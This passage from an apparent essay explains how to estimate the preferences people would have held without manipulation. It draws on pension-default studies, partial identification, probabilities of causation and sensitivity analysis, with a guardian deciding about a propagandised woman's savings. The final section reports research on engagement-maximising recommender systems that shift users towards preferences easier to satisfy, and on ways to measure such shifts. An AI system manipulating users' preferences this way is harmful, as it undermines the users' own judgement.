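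The third assumption would fail for people who never get round to saving under either default and regret it later. The fourth can't be checked for individuals, because each employee faced only one default. Participation was higher under opt-out in every group defined by income, age, sex and race, which is what we would expect if the fourth assumption holds, but there could still be a few people who would go against either default.

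### Counting the people who went against the default

Under opt-in, anyone who joined went against the default. The assumptions imply that these people, 49.1 per cent of recruits, would have joined under either form and wanted to. Under opt-out, the 14.1 per cent who declined went against the default, so they would have stayed out under either form. Since the two groups of recruits are assumed to be alike, the shares can be added:

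resistant = 49.1 + 14.1 = 63.2 per cent

resistant employees who want to join = 49.1 / 63.2 = 77.7 per cent.

This works even though nobody can tell whether a particular employee who followed the default was resistant. If some employees were contrary after all, the calculation would count half of them as wanting to join and half as wanting to stay out. That would pull the result towards 50 per cent, so the true figure for resistant employees would be higher than 77.7 per cent.

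In *Opt-in or Opt-out?*, Bucher-Koenen, Wallossek and Winter (2026) observed the same people under both defaults. In 2013 Germany began automatically enrolling workers with low-paid "mini-jobs" in the public pension system. Of 10,376 workers who started such jobs both before and after the change, 63 per cent never enrolled, 2 per cent always did and 17 per cent followed the default every time. The other 18 per cent fitted none of these patterns, so it may be too simple to divide everyone into those who resist the default and those who follow it.

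About 3 per cent of resistant German workers (2 of every 65) wanted the pension, compared with 78 per cent at the American firm. Most mini-job workers gained little by enrolling, and their employers contributed the same amount whether or not they enrolled. The choices of people who resist a default therefore show what they think of that particular offer, and they may think differently of another.

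### When resistant people valued something else

The remaining 36.8 per cent of the American employees were swayed. If being easy to sway had nothing to do with wanting the plan, 77.7 per cent of them would have wanted it too. Selection into susceptibility means that the two are related.

Let V(0) be 1 for people who would hold some value without the influence and 0 for everyone else, and let R be 1 for people who resist and 0 for those who are swayed. In this notation, Goldin and Reck's formula is

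E[V(0)] = E[V(0) | R = 1] − cov(V(0), R) / E[R].

The left-hand side is the share of the whole population that would hold the value, and the first term on the right is the share among resistant people. The covariance, cov, is positive if people who would hold the value resist more often than others, and negative if they resist less often. If it is zero, the two shares are equal.

Suppose that 100 people watch Nora's videos, and that nobody's values would have changed without them. Sixty people resist. Before the videos, 18 of those 60 (30 per cent) put independence first. The other 40 are swayed and now put the group first. Before the videos, 24 of those 40 (60 per cent) put independence first, and 16 put something else first, such as family or religion.

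An observer who used the people who resisted to judge those who were swayed would estimate 30 per cent, half the true figure. Of all 100 people, 18 both resisted and put independence first. If resisting were unrelated to values, we would expect 0.60 × 42, or about 25. The covariance between resisting and putting independence first is 0.18 − 0.252 = −0.072, and dividing it by 0.60, the share who resisted, gives −0.12. Subtracting this from 0.30 gives 0.42, the correct share for the whole group.

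That calculation used the swayed people's earlier values, which a real observer wouldn't have. But if a lottery had decided who received the videos, the observer could survey people who didn't receive them and find that 42 per cent put independence first. About 42 of the 100 viewers would then have done so too. The resistant viewers account for 18 of them, which leaves 24 among the 40 who were swayed:

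(0.42 − 0.60 × 0.30) / 0.40 = 0.60.

This recovers the true 60 per cent. Besides the usual assumptions about interference and measurement, it requires that viewers were chosen at random and that the resistant viewers still hold the values they would have held without the videos.

The observer must also know who resisted. In the example this is easy, because everyone who now puts the group first was swayed. But suppose 10 of the resistant viewers had always put the group first. Fifty people would now do so, and the same subtraction would give 24 out of 50, or 48 per cent. That figure is right for the 50 as a whole but not for the 40 who were swayed. The observer could detect the problem from the unexposed survey, where about 10 per cent of people would also put the group first. The observer could then subtract 10 from the 50, as long as the videos had not turned anyone against the group.

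This calculation also magnifies small errors, because it divides them by the share of viewers who were swayed. If the unexposed survey is off by 3 points, the estimate for swayed viewers is off by 3 / 0.40, or 7.5 points. If the videos had swayed only a tenth of viewers, the same survey error would put the estimate off by 30 points.

### Who went along with the default

Every employee faced one default or the other, so Goldin and Reck had no unexposed group. Instead, they looked for signs of selection by estimating, for each combination of income, age, sex and race, how many employees were resistant and how many of those wanted the plan.

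The share of employees who were resistant was strongly related to the share of resistant employees who wanted the plan. Where the first was 10 points higher, the second was typically about 8 points higher. Employees earning over $50,000 were 40 points more likely to be resistant than those earning under $20,000, and the resistant employees in the higher-earning group were 41 points more likely to want the plan than those in the lower-earning group. Selection here runs the opposite way from the example with the videos, so judging the swayed employees by the resistant ones probably exaggerates how many wanted to join.

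This evidence compares groups, and the relationship within each group could in principle be reversed. But selection would vanish overall only if the relationship within groups exactly cancelled the one between them, and Goldin and Reck see little reason to expect that.

In all four groups of employees under thirty who earned less than $20,000, most resistant employees preferred to stay out of the plan. They may have been impatient, in which case their choices would not show what was best for them. Or they may have had a good reason, because employees who left within two years lost the company's contributions. Groups in which fewer people wanted the plan also had fewer people who stayed for two years, and a straight line fitted to the groups explained over 90 per cent of the variation in how many stayed. This supports the second explanation, but low pay might make people both more impatient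 and more likely to leave.

### Three answers for the same employees

Goldin and Reck estimated what the swayed employees wanted in three ways.

| Assumption about the swayed employees | Swayed who want to join | All employees who want to join |
|---|---|---|
| They want the same as resistant employees | 77.7% | 77.7% |
| They want the same as resistant employees of similar income, age, sex and race | 70.9% | 75.0% |
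| They went along because little was at stake for them | 56.1% | 69.2% |

The second estimate comes from matching, and an invented firm can illustrate why it is lower than the first. The firm has 100 well-paid employees, 80 of them resistant, and 100 low-paid employees, 40 of them resistant. Among the resistant employees, 90 per cent of the well-paid and 50 per cent of the low-paid want the plan, which makes 92 out of 120, or 77 per cent. But the 80 swayed employees are mostly low-paid, with 60 low-paid and only 20 well-paid. Applying the same percentages to them gives 18 well-paid and 30 low-paid employees who would want the plan, or 60 per cent of the 80.

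Matching corrects only for recorded differences. If more able employees are both harder to sway and keener on the plan than others of the same income, age, sex and race, the estimate of 70.9 per cent is still too high.

The third estimate uses a model of why people follow defaults. Let Δ be what an employee would gain by being in the plan (negative for a loss), and let γ be the trouble of going against the default. Employees go against an unwanted default only if the gain or loss is larger than γ. So the swayed are the people who don't care much either way, and they are more evenly divided than people with strong feelings.

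Suppose the gains follow a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ, and treat the whole firm as a single group. The 49.1 per cent who join under opt-in have gains above γ, which puts γ about 0.02 standard deviations above the average. The 14.1 per cent who decline under opt-out have losses larger than γ, which puts −γ about 1.08 standard deviations below the average. So

(γ − μ) / σ = 0.02 and (−γ − μ) / σ = −1.08.

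Adding the two equations gives μ = 0.53σ. On a bell curve with that average, about 70 per cent of people have a gain above zero and so want the plan. Resistant employees make up 49.1 points of that 70. The other 21 points come from the 36.8 per cent of employees who were swayed, so about 57 per cent of swayed employees want the plan. Goldin and Reck did the calculation separately for each kind of employee and got 56.1 per cent. The standard error is 4.7 points, so the true figure under this model could be slightly below half.

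Goldin and Reck show that the first and third estimates are opposite extremes of one model. If going against the default is about equally difficult for everyone, the swayed differ from the resistant in how much they care, and the estimate is close to the lower figure. If the difficulty varies enormously, the swayed are mostly people who find forms difficult, whatever they want, and the estimate approaches 77.7 per cent. Two participation rates aren't enough to work out how much the difficulty varies, so the gap of more than 20 points comes from an assumption about something nobody measured. Without any such assumption, every answer from 0 to 100 per cent is consistent with the data.

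The German data suggest that both explanations are partly right. Bucher-Koenen and colleagues found that the default raised enrolment by 14 points less among workers who earned so little that they had to top up their contributions to a legal minimum. It raised enrolment by 9 points more among workers within a year of qualifying for some type of pension. People evidently respond to what they stand to gain or lose. But the default also had almost twice as large an effect on workers who were mistaken about whether they were enrolled, and many of them probably weren't weighing gains and losses at all. If the American employees were similar, the share of swayed employees who wanted the plan was probably between the two extremes.

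### Making people harder to sway

An observer could avoid choosing between these models by finding out directly what some of the swayed people want. Goldin and Reck suggest changing how easily people are swayed without changing what they want, and call anything that does this a decision quality instrument. For example, researchers could ask randomly chosen people to memorise a ten-digit number before choosing. The distraction may make them more likely to follow a default, but it gives them no reason to prefer a different option. A simpler form could make people less likely to follow the default.

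Their example is an internet company that asks customers whether it may use their data for advertising. The figures are hypothetical percentages of all customers.

| | Easier to sway | Harder to sway |
|---|---|---|
| Agree under opt-in | 40 | 45 |
| Agree under opt-out | 65 | 50 |
| Resistant | 75 | 95 |
| Resistant and want to share their data | 40 | 45 |

When customers are easier to sway, 40 of the 75 resistant customers, or 53 per cent, want to share their data. When customers are harder to sway, 20 more are resistant, but the number who are resistant and want to share rises by only 5. So 25 per cent of the added 20 want to share.

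Those 20 customers are most of the 25 who were initially swayed. Even if the other 5 all wanted to share their data, that would make only 10 of the 25, or 40 per cent. Judging the 25 by the resistant customers would have given 53 per cent and wrongly suggested that most of them were happy to share.

The method works only if people are randomly assigned to conditions, and if the conditions meant to make people harder to sway make no one easier to sway. The conditions must also not change what people want. Goldin and Reck suggest that an employer could offer financial counselling to randomly chosen employees, but a counsellor might persuade someone to start wanting a pension. The estimate is also imprecise when the conditions make few people harder to sway. In the privacy example, if the added number who want to share were 6 instead of 5, the estimate would rise from 25 to 30 per cent.

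A warning might serve the same purpose for propaganda. Suppose we tell randomly chosen viewers, before the videos start, that the makers want to replace viewers' trust in their own judgement. Without the warning, 60 of every 100 viewers resist, and 18 of those put independence first. With it, 75 resist, and 27 of those put independence first. The warning therefore protected 15 people, and 9 of them, or 60 per cent, put independence first. We can calculate this without knowing which 15 they are. They would have been swayed without the warning, but they still have the values that the videos would have replaced.

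Researchers would have to set up this experiment before people watched the videos, so it comes too late for anyone who has already seen them. The warning about losing independence might itself make later viewers value independence more. Nora might also have been one of the 25 whom the warning would not have protected, and the experiment does not show what they valued.

### Experts as the comparison people

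Goldin and Reck use whoever went against a default as their comparison people. Other economists choose comparison people in advance for their knowledge. Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues (2015), in *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?*, used pharmacists' purchases to judge whether other shoppers were making a mistake when they paid extra for national brands. In 2013, an American pharmacy chain charged $6.29 for 100 Bayer aspirin and $1.99 for its own brand, which had the same dose of the same active ingredient. Ordinary households chose a national brand for 26 per cent of their headache remedies, and pharmacists for only 9 per cent. After the researchers adjusted for income, other personal characteristics, and where and when people shopped, households whose main shopper was a pharmacist or doctor still bought national brands 15 percentage points less often than other households.

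Calling the difference a mistake means assuming that well-informed and badly informed shoppers would benefit equally from the brand. An observer needs the same kind of resemblance between Nora and her comparison people. To check the assumption, Bronnenberg and colleagues compared doctors with lawyers, who have similar social standing but know less about medicine. They also looked at people who had left health care jobs, since working pharmacists might get free samples. Most convincingly, they found that occupation made little difference among shoppers who could name every active ingredient and believed that store brands were just as safe. This suggests that pharmacists choose differently because of what they know, not because of unusual tastes.

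The assumption could still be wrong if believing in a brand makes the pills work better. Bronnenberg and colleagues acknowledge that informing shoppers who believe in the brand might then leave them worse off. A pharmacist's choice would be a poor guide for them, even though the pharmacist is right about the ingredients.

Experts' behaviour can also be hard to interpret. *A Taste of Their Own Medicine* (Finkelstein, Persson and colleagues, 2022) examined how often patients in Sweden followed 63 medication guidelines. Patients without a doctor in the family did so 54.4 per cent of the time. Doctors and their close relatives did so 3.8 percentage points less often than similar patients. If doctors' choices showed what informed patients want, other patients would be following the guidelines too closely. But doctors' choices alone can't show whether they know when a guideline doesn't suit them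 or are careless about their own treatment.

Expertise helps even less with values. Pharmacists are more likely to know whether two aspirins contain the same ingredient, which is a question of fact. Someone who has studied Nora's movement for twenty years knows how its videos persuade people, but that gives us no reason to expect them to rank independence and loyalty as Nora would have.

### Different influences sway different people

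De Bresser and Knoef (2025), in *Different defaults affect different groups differently*, found evidence against the idea that some people are hard to influence in general. If such people existed, an observer could consult them about every case. The study took place in the Netherlands, where most people have high, compulsory pensions. In a survey experiment, respondents could keep their contributions as they were, suspend them or double them, for one, three or five years. Making a three-year suspension the default raised the share of people who chose it by 22 percentage points. Making a three-year doubling the default had an effect of about the same size.

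But the two defaults swayed different people. The suspension default most strongly affected people with low incomes and high pension entitlements. The doubling default affected impulsive people most, but also patient people and people who don't procrastinate. Two influences can therefore change the same number of choices even when very different people resist each one.

It is less certain which groups each default affects. An earlier paper on the experiment, *Heterogeneous Default Effects on Retirement Saving* (2019), reported that the suspension default affected women more than men and university graduates less than others. But both it and the later version linked the doubling default to weak self-control.

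If propaganda works in a similar way, someone who resists videos that promote loyalty might be swayed by videos that promote independence. People who have resisted salesmen, advertisers and other movements would then be no better a comparison for Nora than anyone else with her characteristics.

### A default leaves preferences alone

The whole comparison is limited because Nora's videos changed what she wants, while a default can enrol an employee without changing her preferences. Suppose an employee wanted to stay out of the pension plan but was enrolled because she never read the form. When she notices the deduction on her payslip, she can still decide that she would rather have the money. If someone now offers Nora a chance to leave the movement, she will decide by the values it gave her.

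Permanent manipulation violates the formal argument's assumption of frame separability, that each person has one preference whatever the default. A permanently swayed person has two, V(0) and V(1), and only V(1) still guides what she does.

The calculation that produced 77.7 per cent also needs two opposite defaults, because opt-in enrolment shows which resistant people want to join and opt-out enrolment shows which don't. To repeat it for Nora, an observer would need a second movement that pushed people towards independence and swayed exactly the same people as the first. The Dutch results make that unlikely. The subtraction with a random unexposed group still works, because it uses the values of people whom the videos never reached or never changed.

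Goldin and Reck warn that removing the effect of a default leaves other distortions in place. Someone who would avoid the plan under either form might do so out of impatience they regret. This matters less for Nora, because her V(0) includes every effect, good or bad, that her parents, schools and employers had on her values.

Some swayed people may have had no settled preference to recover. Goldin and Reck mention this view and say that anyone who holds it can stop the analysis once they know what the resistant people want. The view is quite plausible for a new employee who has never thought about pensions, but less so for a woman who had spent fifty years deciding when to go along with others and when not to.

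Mistakes are also easier to correct with pensions. If a company wrongly assumes that its swayed employees want to save, some of them will notice and leave the plan, and the company will learn from it. If a guardian acts on the wrong estimate of Nora's V(0), Nora may well object, but she would also object to the right estimate if it conflicted with her current values, so the guardian can't tell from her objection alone that the estimate is wrong.

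## Giving a range instead of a single answer for one person

Goldin and Reck estimated that 56.1, 70.9 or 77.7 per cent of swayed employees wanted the pension plan, depending on an assumption that nobody could check. An observer in their position could pick one assumption and report one number, or could use what economists call partial identification and report every answer that fits both the data and the assumptions the observer is willing to defend.

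### Starting with the data alone

In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), the economist Charles Manski recommends first working out what the data allow without any assumptions about the missing part, then adding assumptions one at a time.

Suppose Nora's movement reached 300 of the 1,000 adults in a town. A survey of the other 700, whose answers the movement has not affected, finds that 400 put independence first. Nobody knows how many of the 300 would have done so without the movement. If none would have, the share for the whole town is 40 per cent, and if all would have, it is 70 per cent. The data alone cannot narrow this range, which is 30 points wide because V(0) is missing for 30 per cent of the people.

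A larger survey of the same kind wouldn't narrow the range, since it would include more people whose V(0) is missing. Economists call this an identification problem, to distinguish it from sampling error, which does shrink as a survey grows.

Researchers often get a single answer by assuming that the missing values resemble the observed ones. The town's share is then 400 out of 700, or 57 per cent. Manski thinks this assumption is rarely believable unless a lottery decided whose values would be missing. Under his "Law of Decreasing Credibility", stronger assumptions make conclusions less believable.

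Weaker assumptions can still narrow the range. Suppose the same method gives ranges of 20 to 60 per cent in a second town and 50 to 100 per cent in a third. If all three towns would have had the same share without the movement, that share must lie in all three ranges, so it is between 50 and 60 per cent. (Manski uses these figures for the patients of three doctors.) In the first town, 500 to 600 people would then have put independence first. The survey found 400 of them among the people the movement never reached, which leaves 100 to 200 among the 300 it did reach, or 33 to 67 per cent. Without the comparison between towns, the range for those 300 people was 0 to 100 per cent. If the three ranges had not overlapped, the towns could not all have had the same share.

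### Three ranges for the pension plan

Goldin and Reck narrowed the range for the employees they studied in the same way. They began with the first three of their four assumptions, which allow for employees who always do the opposite of the default and rule out only answers below 35 per cent.

To see why, let d be the percentage of contrary employees. The 49.1 per cent who joined under opt-in include them, so only 49.1 − d per cent would join under either default. The 14.1 per cent who declined under opt-out also include them, so 14.1 − d per cent would stay out under either default. Everyone else might want either option. The share of employees who want to join therefore lies between

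49.1 − d and 100 − (14.1 − d) = 85.9 + d.

No group can have fewer than zero people, so d can be at most 14.1. At that value the limits are 35 and 100 per cent. The fourth assumption, that nobody is contrary, makes d zero and gives a range of 49.1 to 85.9 per cent.

The last step assumes that employees who want the plan resist the default at least as often as those who don't. This implies that swayed employees want the plan no more often than resistant ones, so the upper limit falls to 77.7 per cent. The pattern across income and age groups supports this assumption. If the pattern had been reversed, the range would have been 77.7 to 85.9 per cent.

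| Assumptions | All employees who want to join | Swayed employees who want to join |
|---|---|---|
| The first three | 35.0–100% | 0–100% |
| Also, nobody is contrary | 49.1–85.9% | 0–100% |
| Also, those who want the plan resist at least as often | 49.1–77.7% | 0–77.7% |

The range for all employees narrows considerably because most were resistant and their choices show what they wanted, but the range for swayed employees hardly narrows. Nora is in the position of a swayed employee, so even if the range for everyone who watched the videos is narrow, her V(0) could still be almost completely uncertain.

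Contrary people can also make behaviour very misleading. Even if 60 per cent of employees joined under each default, as few as 20 per cent might have wanted to, because up to 40 per cent could be contrary.

### The chance that Nora would have held the value anyway

Suppose an observer doesn't know whether the videos changed Nora. She watched them and now puts the group first, as do 80 of every 100 viewers. Among people who never watched, 40 of every 100 put the group first. Assume for now that these people are comparable to the viewers, so that 40 of every 100 viewers would have put the group first without the videos. Nora may or may not be one of those 40.

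Let q be the number of viewers who would put the group first with or without the videos. Then 80 − q do so only because of the videos, and another 40 − q would have done so only without them. That leaves 100 − q − (80 − q) − (40 − q) = q − 20 viewers who would not put the group first in either case. None of these numbers can be negative, so q is between 20 and 40.

| Viewers who put the group first | q = 20 | q = 30 | q = 40 |
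|---|---|---|---|
| With or without the videos | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Only with the videos | 60 | 50 | 40 |
| Only without the videos | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| In neither case | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Chance that a viewer who now puts the group first would have done so anyway | 25% | 37.5% | 50% |

Nora is one of the 80 viewers who now put the group first, so the chance that she would have done so anyway is between 20/80 and 40/80, or 25 to 50 per cent.

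The limits on q are an example of Fréchet bounds. If the share of people with one characteristic is a and the share with another is b, the share with both is at least a + b − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of a and b. Maurice Fréchet published these limits in 1951, developing an idea that George Boole had suggested a century earlier.

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, apply the same reasoning to the probability of necessity, which is the chance that an outcome would not have happened without its supposed cause, given that both happened. For Nora it is between 50 and 75 per cent. They prove that nobody can tighten such limits without further data or assumptions. Even a randomised trial with a million viewers would leave Nora's range at 25 to 50 per cent, because no trial can observe the same person with and without the videos.

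If the videos never put anyone off, q is 40 and the chance is exactly 50 per cent. This assumption, which Tian and Pearl call monotonicity, reduces the range to a single number. It may well be false for propaganda, because a crude video can repel people who had been sympathetic. If the videos repelled 5 of every 100 viewers, q would be 35 and the chance about 44 per cent.

When an influence makes a value more common, assuming that it pushed people only one way always gives the top of the range. Someone who makes this assumption for convenience therefore leans towards concluding that the influence made no difference to the person. The 68 per cent chance that Dieter would have held his opinion without communism was the top of such a range. Since 56 and 38 add up to less than 100, the bottom is 0, so his full range is 0 to 68 per cent.

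Courts have often held an exposure responsible for an illness if it more than doubles the risk. Tian and Pearl show that, if the groups are comparable, this is a cautious test of whether the exposure more likely than not made the difference. In Nora's case, 80 is exactly twice 40, so the chance that the videos made the difference is at least 50 per cent.

### Narrowing the range with other information

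Using people's recorded characteristics can narrow the range without assuming anything more about whether the videos repelled people. Cai (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of 'Probabilities of Causation'*, calculates the limits separately for each type of person and then combines them. Suppose 50 of the 100 viewers belonged to clubs, and viewers and non-viewers are comparable both among club members and among non-members.

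- All 50 club members who watched now put the group first, and 30 of them would have done so without the videos.
- Of the 50 other viewers, 30 now put the group first, and 10 of the 50 would have done so without the videos.

The totals are still 80 and 40. Every club member who watched now puts the group first, so exactly 30 of them would do so with or without the videos. Between 0 and 10 of the other viewers would too. The total is therefore 30 to 40 of the 80, which narrows the range from 25–50 to 37.5–50 per cent. But an observer who knows whether Nora belonged to a club should use the figure for her own type, which is 60 per cent if she did and 0 to 33 per cent if she didn't. Both lie at least partly outside the range for viewers in general.

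A different kind of data can help even more. Tian and Pearl invent a lawsuit over Mr A, who died after choosing to take a painkiller. In a randomised trial, 16 of every 1,000 patients died with the drug and 14 of every 1,000 died without it, which makes the drug look nearly harmless. But among 2,000 patients who chose for themselves, 2 of the 1,000 who took the drug died, compared with 28 of the 1,000 who didn't.

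According to the trial, 14 in every 1,000 would die without the drug, which is 28 of these 2,000 patients. All 28 of those deaths occurred among people who didn't take it. So nobody who chose the drug would have died without it, which means the drug killed Mr A. The usual reading of the trial alone would have put the chance that it did at only 12.5 per cent. Tian and Pearl made up the figures so that the range would disappear completely, and real data would usually only narrow it. For Nora, the equivalent would be a lottery that kept the videos from a random group, combined with a survey of people who could have watched and chose not to.

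Nora's questionnaire has a scale from 0 to 10 instead of two answers. Shu and Li (2026) prove in *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation* that one formula gives the tightest possible limits when causes and outcomes can take any number of separate values.

### When the comparison people may be different

The range of 25 to 50 per cent covers every possible link between what viewers would have valued and how easily the videos swayed them, so it allows for selection into susceptibility. It does not allow for selection into exposure, which would make the 40 per cent figure wrong for viewers.

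Suppose the 40 per cent could be wrong by up to 10 points in either direction. If the true figure is 30 per cent, the same calculation gives a chance of 12.5 to 37.5 per cent. If it is 50 per cent, the chance is 37.5 to 62.5 per cent. The full range is therefore 12.5 to 62.5 per cent, twice as wide as before. Assuming that the videos pushed only one way would narrow the range to 37.5 to 62.5 per cent, but would no longer give a single number.

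Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, call a limit like the 10 points a bounded-variation assumption. For American election polls, in which often fewer than 2 per cent of people respond, they limit how far nonrespondents' candidate preferences can differ from respondents'.

The statistician Paul Rosenbaum developed a way to test how much unrecorded differences between people could change a study's conclusion. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains it for matched pairs. Suppose two people have the same recorded characteristics and only one of them watched the videos. If no unrecorded difference affected who watched, each was equally likely to be the viewer. Rosenbaum allows their odds of watching to differ by a factor of up to Γ (gamma). Each person's chance of being the viewer then lies between 1/(1 + Γ) and Γ/(1 +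 Γ), which is 40 to 60 per cent when Γ = 1.5. Researchers calculate how far an unrecorded difference of this size could weaken their conclusion, and raise Γ until the conclusion no longer holds.

Researchers usually use Rosenbaum's method to test whether an influence had any effect, but the same limit can also set Nora's range. If the odds of watching differ by at most a factor of Γ among people with the same record, then the odds that viewers would have put the group first without the videos differ from the odds for non-viewers by at most the same factor. Forty per cent means odds of 2 to 3. Multiplying by 1.5 gives even odds, or 50 per cent, and dividing by 1.5 gives odds of 4 to 9, or 31 per cent. A Γ of 1.5 therefore gives nearly the same range as the 10-point allowance.

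| Γ | Viewers who would have put the group first without the videos | Chance that Nora would have |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 25–50% |
| 1.5 | 31–50% | 13–63% |
| 2 | 25–57% | 6–71% |
| 3 | 18–67% | 0–83% |

With these figures, the upper limit is already 50 per cent when Γ is 1, so any doubt about comparability undermines the claim that the videos probably made the difference. If only 20 per cent of non-viewers put the group first, the claim would hold until Γ reached about 2.7.

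Someone has to decide how large a Γ is plausible. *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015) describes advice to rely on subject experts when making assumptions about unmeasured traits. Recorded traits may also be a rough guide. If club membership is the strongest known predictor of watching and doubles the odds, an unrecorded trait that triples them would be surprising, though not impossible.

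### Deciding about Nora's savings

Nora now wants to give her savings to the movement, and her guardian must decide whether to allow it. Suppose the guardian's duty is to follow V(0), and that Nora would have wanted to make the gift only if she would have put the group first anyway. The chance that she would have put the group first anyway is between 12.5 and 62.5 per cent.

The guardian can approve the gift, refuse it, or allow a modest gift each year and protect the rest of Nora's money. The table shows invented scores from 0 to 10 for each result, along with each option's average score at the two ends of the range.

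| Option | She would have wanted the gift | She would not | Average at 12.5% | Average at 62.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 10 | 0 | 1.3 | 6.3 |
| Refuse | 4 | 10 | 9.3 | 6.3 |
| Yearly sum | 7 | 8 | 7.9 | 7.4 |

Approving the gift scores lower than the yearly sum at both ends of the range. The averages change in a straight line, so approving the gift also scores lower everywhere in between. Decision theorists call such an option dominated, and the guardian can reject it without knowing anything more about Nora. Choosing between the other two options is harder, and reasonable rules give different answers.

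The maximin rule, which the statistician Abraham Wald studied, picks the option with the best worst case. The lowest possible average is 7.4 for the yearly sum and 6.3 for refusing, so the rule picks the yearly sum.

Leonard Savage thought Wald's rule too pessimistic and, in a 1951 review of Wald's book, suggested choosing the option with the smallest maximum regret, a rule called minimax regret. Regret is how far an option falls short of the best one available in the same circumstances. At 12.5 per cent, refusing is best and the yearly sum falls short by 1.4. At 62.5 per cent, the yearly sum is best and refusing falls short by 1.1. Refusing has the smaller maximum regret, so it is the choice under this rule.

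A guardian could also set a minimum and keep only the options that meet it across the whole range. With a minimum of 7, only the yearly sum qualifies. With a minimum of 6, refusing also qualifies, and the guardian could choose between the two based on Nora's present wishes.

Manski accepts that when no option dominates, we can call a choice reasonable but not optimal. A single estimate would hide the fact that no option dominates. Refusing and the yearly sum have the same average when the chance is 40 per cent. A guardian who estimated 35 per cent would confidently refuse, and one who estimated 50 per cent would confidently allow the yearly sum, although the same evidence fits both estimates.

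The scores matter as much as the range. If the score for refusing a gift Nora would have wanted were 6 instead of 4, refusing would be the best option throughout the range. Whoever sets the scores decides how bad each mistake would be, and data about comparison people cannot determine that.

Manski also points out that someone choosing for many people can treat some of them one way and the rest another, which limits the harm if either treatment turns out to be worse. A guardian deciding only for Nora can instead divide her money, as the yearly sum does.

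### Are wide ranges useful?

In 1954 Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey reviewed Alfred Kinsey's surveys of sexual behaviour. They suggested calculating how wrong a survey could be if we knew nothing about the people who didn't answer. Manski recounts that Cochran later thought the resulting margins too large to be useful. Nora's guardian might object to a range of 12.5 to 62.5 per cent for the same reason, since it could mean either "probably not" or "probably".

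Manski replies that if the data leave a range of answers, a single answer must rest on an assumption, which may be false even if the report doesn't mention it. Telling the guardian "50 per cent" assumes that the videos repelled nobody and that viewers and non-viewers were perfectly comparable. Someone who can defend both assumptions can justifiably give that number. A guardian who sees the range first knows that accepting the number means accepting those assumptions.

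Researchers can also get a narrow answer by changing the question to one about a smaller group. The warning experiment gave an exact figure, 9 out of 15, but only for the people the warning protected. Among all 40 people the videos swayed, between 9 and 34 (22.5 to 85 per cent) would have put independence first. Manski criticises economists for preferring exact figures about whichever group a method happens to reach, and quotes Tukey in favour of "an approximate answer to the right question".

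A more capable analyst, human or AI, would still have to make this choice. Dominitz and Manski argue that we can learn about missing outcomes only from a different kind of data or from assumptions.

The complaint about wide ranges is fair when the range ignores good evidence. Dominitz and Manski suggest the word "nihilist" for a decision maker who disregards credible information. An observer who reported 0 to 100 per cent for Nora despite having a good survey of comparable people would make that mistake.

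A range also depends on judgement, because somebody chose the 10-point allowance. Allowing for an error of 15 points in the comparison would widen the range to about 6 to 69 per cent. The guardian still should not approve the whole gift, because the yearly sum has the higher average until the chance reaches about 73 per cent.

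## Recommender users: learning from other people's histories

If a recommender system showed Nora the videos, the company running it may still have a log of every video it offered her and which ones she chose. The log starts when the influence did, so it contains no baseline from before it. But her early choices may show what she was like at the start, and other users' logs may show how a person who started out similar would have changed if shown different videos.

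In 2022 Carroll and colleagues proposed a way to combine the two. They wanted companies to find out, before releasing a new recommender, how it would change its users. They were especially worried about systems trained to maximise engagement over a long period, because such a system can increase engagement by shifting people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) describes two broad ways to model such shifts. Researchers can borrow equations from psychology and from studies of how opinions spread, or they can learn the pattern from data, as Carroll and colleagues did.

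### Working back to the first day

At each step the recommender offers a list of items and the user picks one. Carroll and colleagues represent an item x and a user's preferences u as arrows of length 1. The item is worth 1 to the user if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The chance of picking x is proportional to

(share of the list that x takes up) × e^(β × worth of x to the user).

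The number β measures how reliably people pick what they prefer. This formula is the choice model, and the method takes it as known.

Nobody can observe u, so there are no correct answers to train a network on. Instead, a network takes in part of a user's history and gives probabilities for the user's preferences at some other moment. The choice model turns these into a predicted choice, and training adjusts the network until its predictions fit what users really chose. Carroll and colleagues train two networks this way to estimate counterfactual preferences:

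- The initial preference network takes in everything after a user's first choice and estimates the preferences the user started with.
- The counterfactual network takes in those starting preferences and the history so far, and estimates the user's next preferences. It learns by reconstructing users' real histories.

Suppose Nora's log covers ten evenings, and on each one the site offered equal numbers of videos about travelling alone and about belonging to a group. From the last nine evenings, the initial preference network gives a probability of 0.4 that she started out preferring solo travel. On the first evening she chose a solo travel video. If β is 1 and the two kinds of video are at right angles, someone who prefers solo travel picks it at odds of e to 1, or 73 per cent of the time, and someone who prefers groups picks it 27 per cent of the time. The probability that she started out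 preferring solo travel is therefore

(0.4 × 0.73) / (0.4 × 0.73 + 0.6 × 0.27) = 0.64.

The program then simulates Nora under another recommender. For each of ten evenings, it draws a list from that recommender, uses the counterfactual network to simulate her choice, and adds both to the simulated history. It runs the whole simulation many times and averages the results. Suppose 80 per cent of simulated users who start out preferring solo travel still prefer it at the end, and 30 per cent of those who start out preferring groups have switched to solo travel. The chance that Nora would now prefer solo travel is then 0.64 × 0.8 + 0.36 × 0.3, or 62 per cent.

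The 64 per cent came from Nora's own log and what the network had learned from other users, while the 80 and 30 per cent came from other users alone. A matched group shows what people like Nora value today, whereas these users show how people change in response to what they see. The influence can have reached these users too, as long as the network has learned their responses correctly.

The log is less useful if the influence was very effective. The six women in the first table all ended up with the same score, so only choices they made before converging could show where each had started.

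### A random feed is not an absence of influence

Carroll and colleagues call the changes under their random recommender "natural preference shifts". Ideally, they would observe these shifts in a user who could see and take in all content directly and had full control over how their own preferences developed. No such user exists, so they use a random list as an approximation, which at least removes the recommender's ability to steer.

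But on a random feed Nora would still have spent her evenings watching videos instead of, say, singing in a choir. A random feed also depends on what people upload, so if the movement makes half of the videos on the site, its videos will fill about half of the feed.

Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that ranking rewards some messages, so people who post learn what spreads, and the supply of posts gradually changes for everyone. If so, a random sample of today's posts would still carry some of the ranking system's influence, which random sampling was supposed to remove.

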